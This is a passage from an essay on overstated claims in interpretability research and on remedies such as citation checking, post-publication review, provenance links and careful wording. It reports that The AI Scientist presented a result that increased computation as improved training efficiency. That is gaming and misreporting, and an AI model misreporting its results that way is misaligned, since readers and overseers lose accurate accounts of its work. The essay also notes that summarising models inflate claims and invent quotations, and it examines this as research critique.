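Several interviewees wanted AI tools to help with checking while a person made the final decision. Fang and colleagues think current tools can detect invented references but can't yet verify whether a source supports a claim. They cite an experiment by Press and colleagues as one sign of the tools' limits. An AI agent identified 35.3 percent of the papers that passages referred to, while people identified 69.7 percent.

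That assessment now seems too pessimistic. Finding an unnamed paper is a different task from comparing a claim with a paper the reviewer already has. In Zyskind's November 2026 experiment, models identified most of their own overstatements when they checked their claims against the full papers. A conference could reasonably try using a model to flag doubtful citations for reviewers, but it would have to measure how many overstatements the model misses in interpretability papers.

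### Can review continue after publication?

Peer review usually ends before other groups have tested a result. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Michael Lan and colleagues) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how the same kind of network works. A third paper later found that both were partly right and that their different methods had made them hard to compare. Someone citing either of the first two would have found no warning in it that its account was only partly right.

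Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could keep reviewing a claim for as long as people use it. They could post replications, failed experiments and short criticisms that would never become papers. Much of this material already exists but is hard to find. For example, a researcher used a different method to retest the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small, and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The researcher reported this in a LessWrong comment, adding that the numbers were hard to interpret.

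The platform would also show what each claim depends on. Users could link a claim to a particular experiment, plot or assumption, then ask what that depends on in turn. The platform could combine their judgments into a score. In a simple version, suppose a claim about a circuit needs three independent things to be true: the measurements are correct (90 percent likely), the patches didn't open an unused route (80 percent), and the score captures the behavior (90 percent). The claim's score is then

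$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.65$$

If a new experiment lowers the middle figure to 30 percent, the score falls to 0.24, and everyone following the claim gets an alert. Lan and colleagues suggest a more elaborate probabilistic logic based on the same principle.

Such a graph could prevent the double-counting described in the previous section, since four reviews that rely on one experiment would all lead back to that experiment. It would need separate entries for narrow and broad versions of a claim, much as Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for small and large models.

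The scores themselves could mislead people, because they look like measurements but are calculated from opinions. Somebody will eventually quote "0.65" without the assumptions behind it. Lan and colleagues insist that the scores are only suggestions, but this kind of caveat is easy to leave out.

Continuous review is still an idea. The platform has no users yet, and it needs many to be useful. Lan and colleagues hope that researchers will join to build a public record of their reviews, as programmers do with their code. They plan to gauge interest through surveys and workshops.

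### Records that tie a claim to its evidence

Another approach is to attach the evidence to the claim in a machine-readable format. *Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2014) presents one for biomedicine. Its smallest record contains a statement and its source. A full record also links to the data, the methods, and any arguments for or against the statement.

Some earlier formats stored only bare facts, such as "mosquitos transmit malaria", which works for settled knowledge but not for findings that researchers are still testing. Clark and colleagues keep the author's sentence, including its hedges, and make translation into formal language optional. A record of the film-review experiment would contain the careful sentence about GPT-2 small, the patching data and any later challenge. An author could then cite the record instead of a survey that mentions the experiment.

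Getting people to create these records is difficult. Clark and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with machine-readable abstracts faltered because authors had little incentive to write them and poor tools for the task. Language models could now draft the records with little effort, but they might change the strength of the claims, as they do in summaries, so an author would still have to check each record.

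*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls for similar links in reports by AI research tools. Many tools keep a log of their searches, but a log doesn't show which passage supports which sentence. The tools also tend to search by topic, so a search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" can find a paper that mentions both X and Y but concludes that the treatment doesn't work.

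Rasheed and colleagues describe an experiment by The AI Scientist, a system that carries out research and writes papers. The system was asked to reduce the computation used in training without losing accuracy. Its method increased both accuracy and computation, but its paper presented the result as improved training efficiency. Linking that conclusion to the computation measurements would have exposed the mismatch.

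They propose judging tools on four measures:

- Provenance coverage is how many of the report's claims have links to evidence.
- Provenance soundness is how well the linked evidence supports them.
- Contradiction transparency is whether readers can see where sources disagree.
- Audit effort is how much work it takes to check a claim.

The soundness measure matters most for claim strength, but it would have to separate overstated claims from unsupported ones, which none of the audits described earlier did. Rasheed and colleagues propose the measures as a standard for future tools but have not yet shown that tools built to meet it overstate claims less.

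### How to check a claim before repeating it

Readers don't have to wait for any of this. Before citing a finding or relying on a machine summary, they can take five steps:

1. Find the original sentence, and read the results and limitations as well as the abstract.
2. Note which models, data and conditions the researchers tested.
3. Compare the rung of the method with the rung of the wording.
4. Look for later tests, including critical ones and forum posts.
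5. Word the claim to match the evidence as it now stands.

Suppose a language model's summary includes the sentence "Researchers have found the feature that represents deception in language models." The source is a 2024 paper by Templeton and colleagues, who reported features related to lying in one model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and warned against reading too much into them. To match the source, the summary should refer to "features related to lying in Claude 3 Sonnet" instead of "the feature that represents deception in language models."

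The verb "represents" is also too strong in "This feature represents the concept of deception." Joshi and colleagues place that claim on the top rung, so observing or changing the feature is not enough to support it. Lin and Liu add that even successful steering shows only that a feature is causally relevant, because the feature may still be a mixture of simpler ones.

Later work gives two more reasons for caution. Leask and colleagues found that the features depend partly on the size of the autoencoder. Features can also fail to fire on cases they seem to cover, and Lan and colleagues therefore recommend checking a feature's recall:

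$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{deceptive passages on which the feature fires}}{\text{all deceptive passages}}$$

A reader who sees only the passages where a feature fires most strongly learns little about the ones it misses. If a feature fired on 30 of 100 deceptive passages and on no honest ones, the name "deception" would look perfect, but an alarm based on that feature would miss the other 70.

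A fair restatement would be "Researchers found sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet that activate on text about lying. This does not show that the features indicate when the model itself is lying."

A reader who finds a claim in a machine summary can give the model the paper and ask for the exact sentence that supports the claim and which systems the paper tested. Searching the paper for that sentence quickly exposes an invented quotation. Asking the model to keep the paper's level of certainty also helps, but it doesn't replace this check.

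The five steps target errors researchers have documented, but no trial has shown how much they help. An author with 80 references also doesn't have time to apply the steps to every one. It makes sense to start with the claims the author's own argument depends on, then check any background claim that sounds surprisingly strong.

### What do these remedies cost?

Careful wording takes more space. The overstated sentence about sentiment has 11 words and its replacement has 43, nearly a quarter of an average machine-learning abstract. An abstract reporting three such findings would have little room for anything else. A reasonable compromise is to keep the model's name and an accurate verb in the abstract and move most of the assumptions to the main text, though this wouldn't fully satisfy Lin and Liu.

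Authors can also use hedges to protect unsupported claims from criticism. "This may be the circuit that computes sentiment" sounds modest, but it suggests the same conclusion as the sentence without "may" and is almost impossible to refute. Joshi and colleagues would still put it on the top rung. If an author adds "may" to every sentence, readers can't tell the strong findings from the weak ones. A specific limit such as "in GPT-2 small" is more useful because other researchers can see from it what to test next.

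A claim can also be too weak, and Bowman warns against such underclaiming. Nanda and colleagues had thorough evidence for how their networks added numbers. If they had written only that some activations "may be associated with" addition, readers could have overlooked one of the field's best-supported results.

Strict standards could also discourage exploratory work. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should cover only the minimum and stay open to revision. Joshi and colleagues likewise say their checklist isn't meant to make publishing harder, and that a narrow claim with clear limits contributes more than a broad one without enough evidence.

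Individual authors still have a reason to avoid careful wording, because abstracts with promotional language tend to attract more citations. A researcher who words her claims carefully may lose readers to a competitor who doesn't. Lin and Liu want NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add their protocol to the submission checklists that all authors complete. If the conferences enforced it, careful authors would be at less of a disadvantage, but experience with medical guidelines suggests that adding it to a checklist won't be enough.
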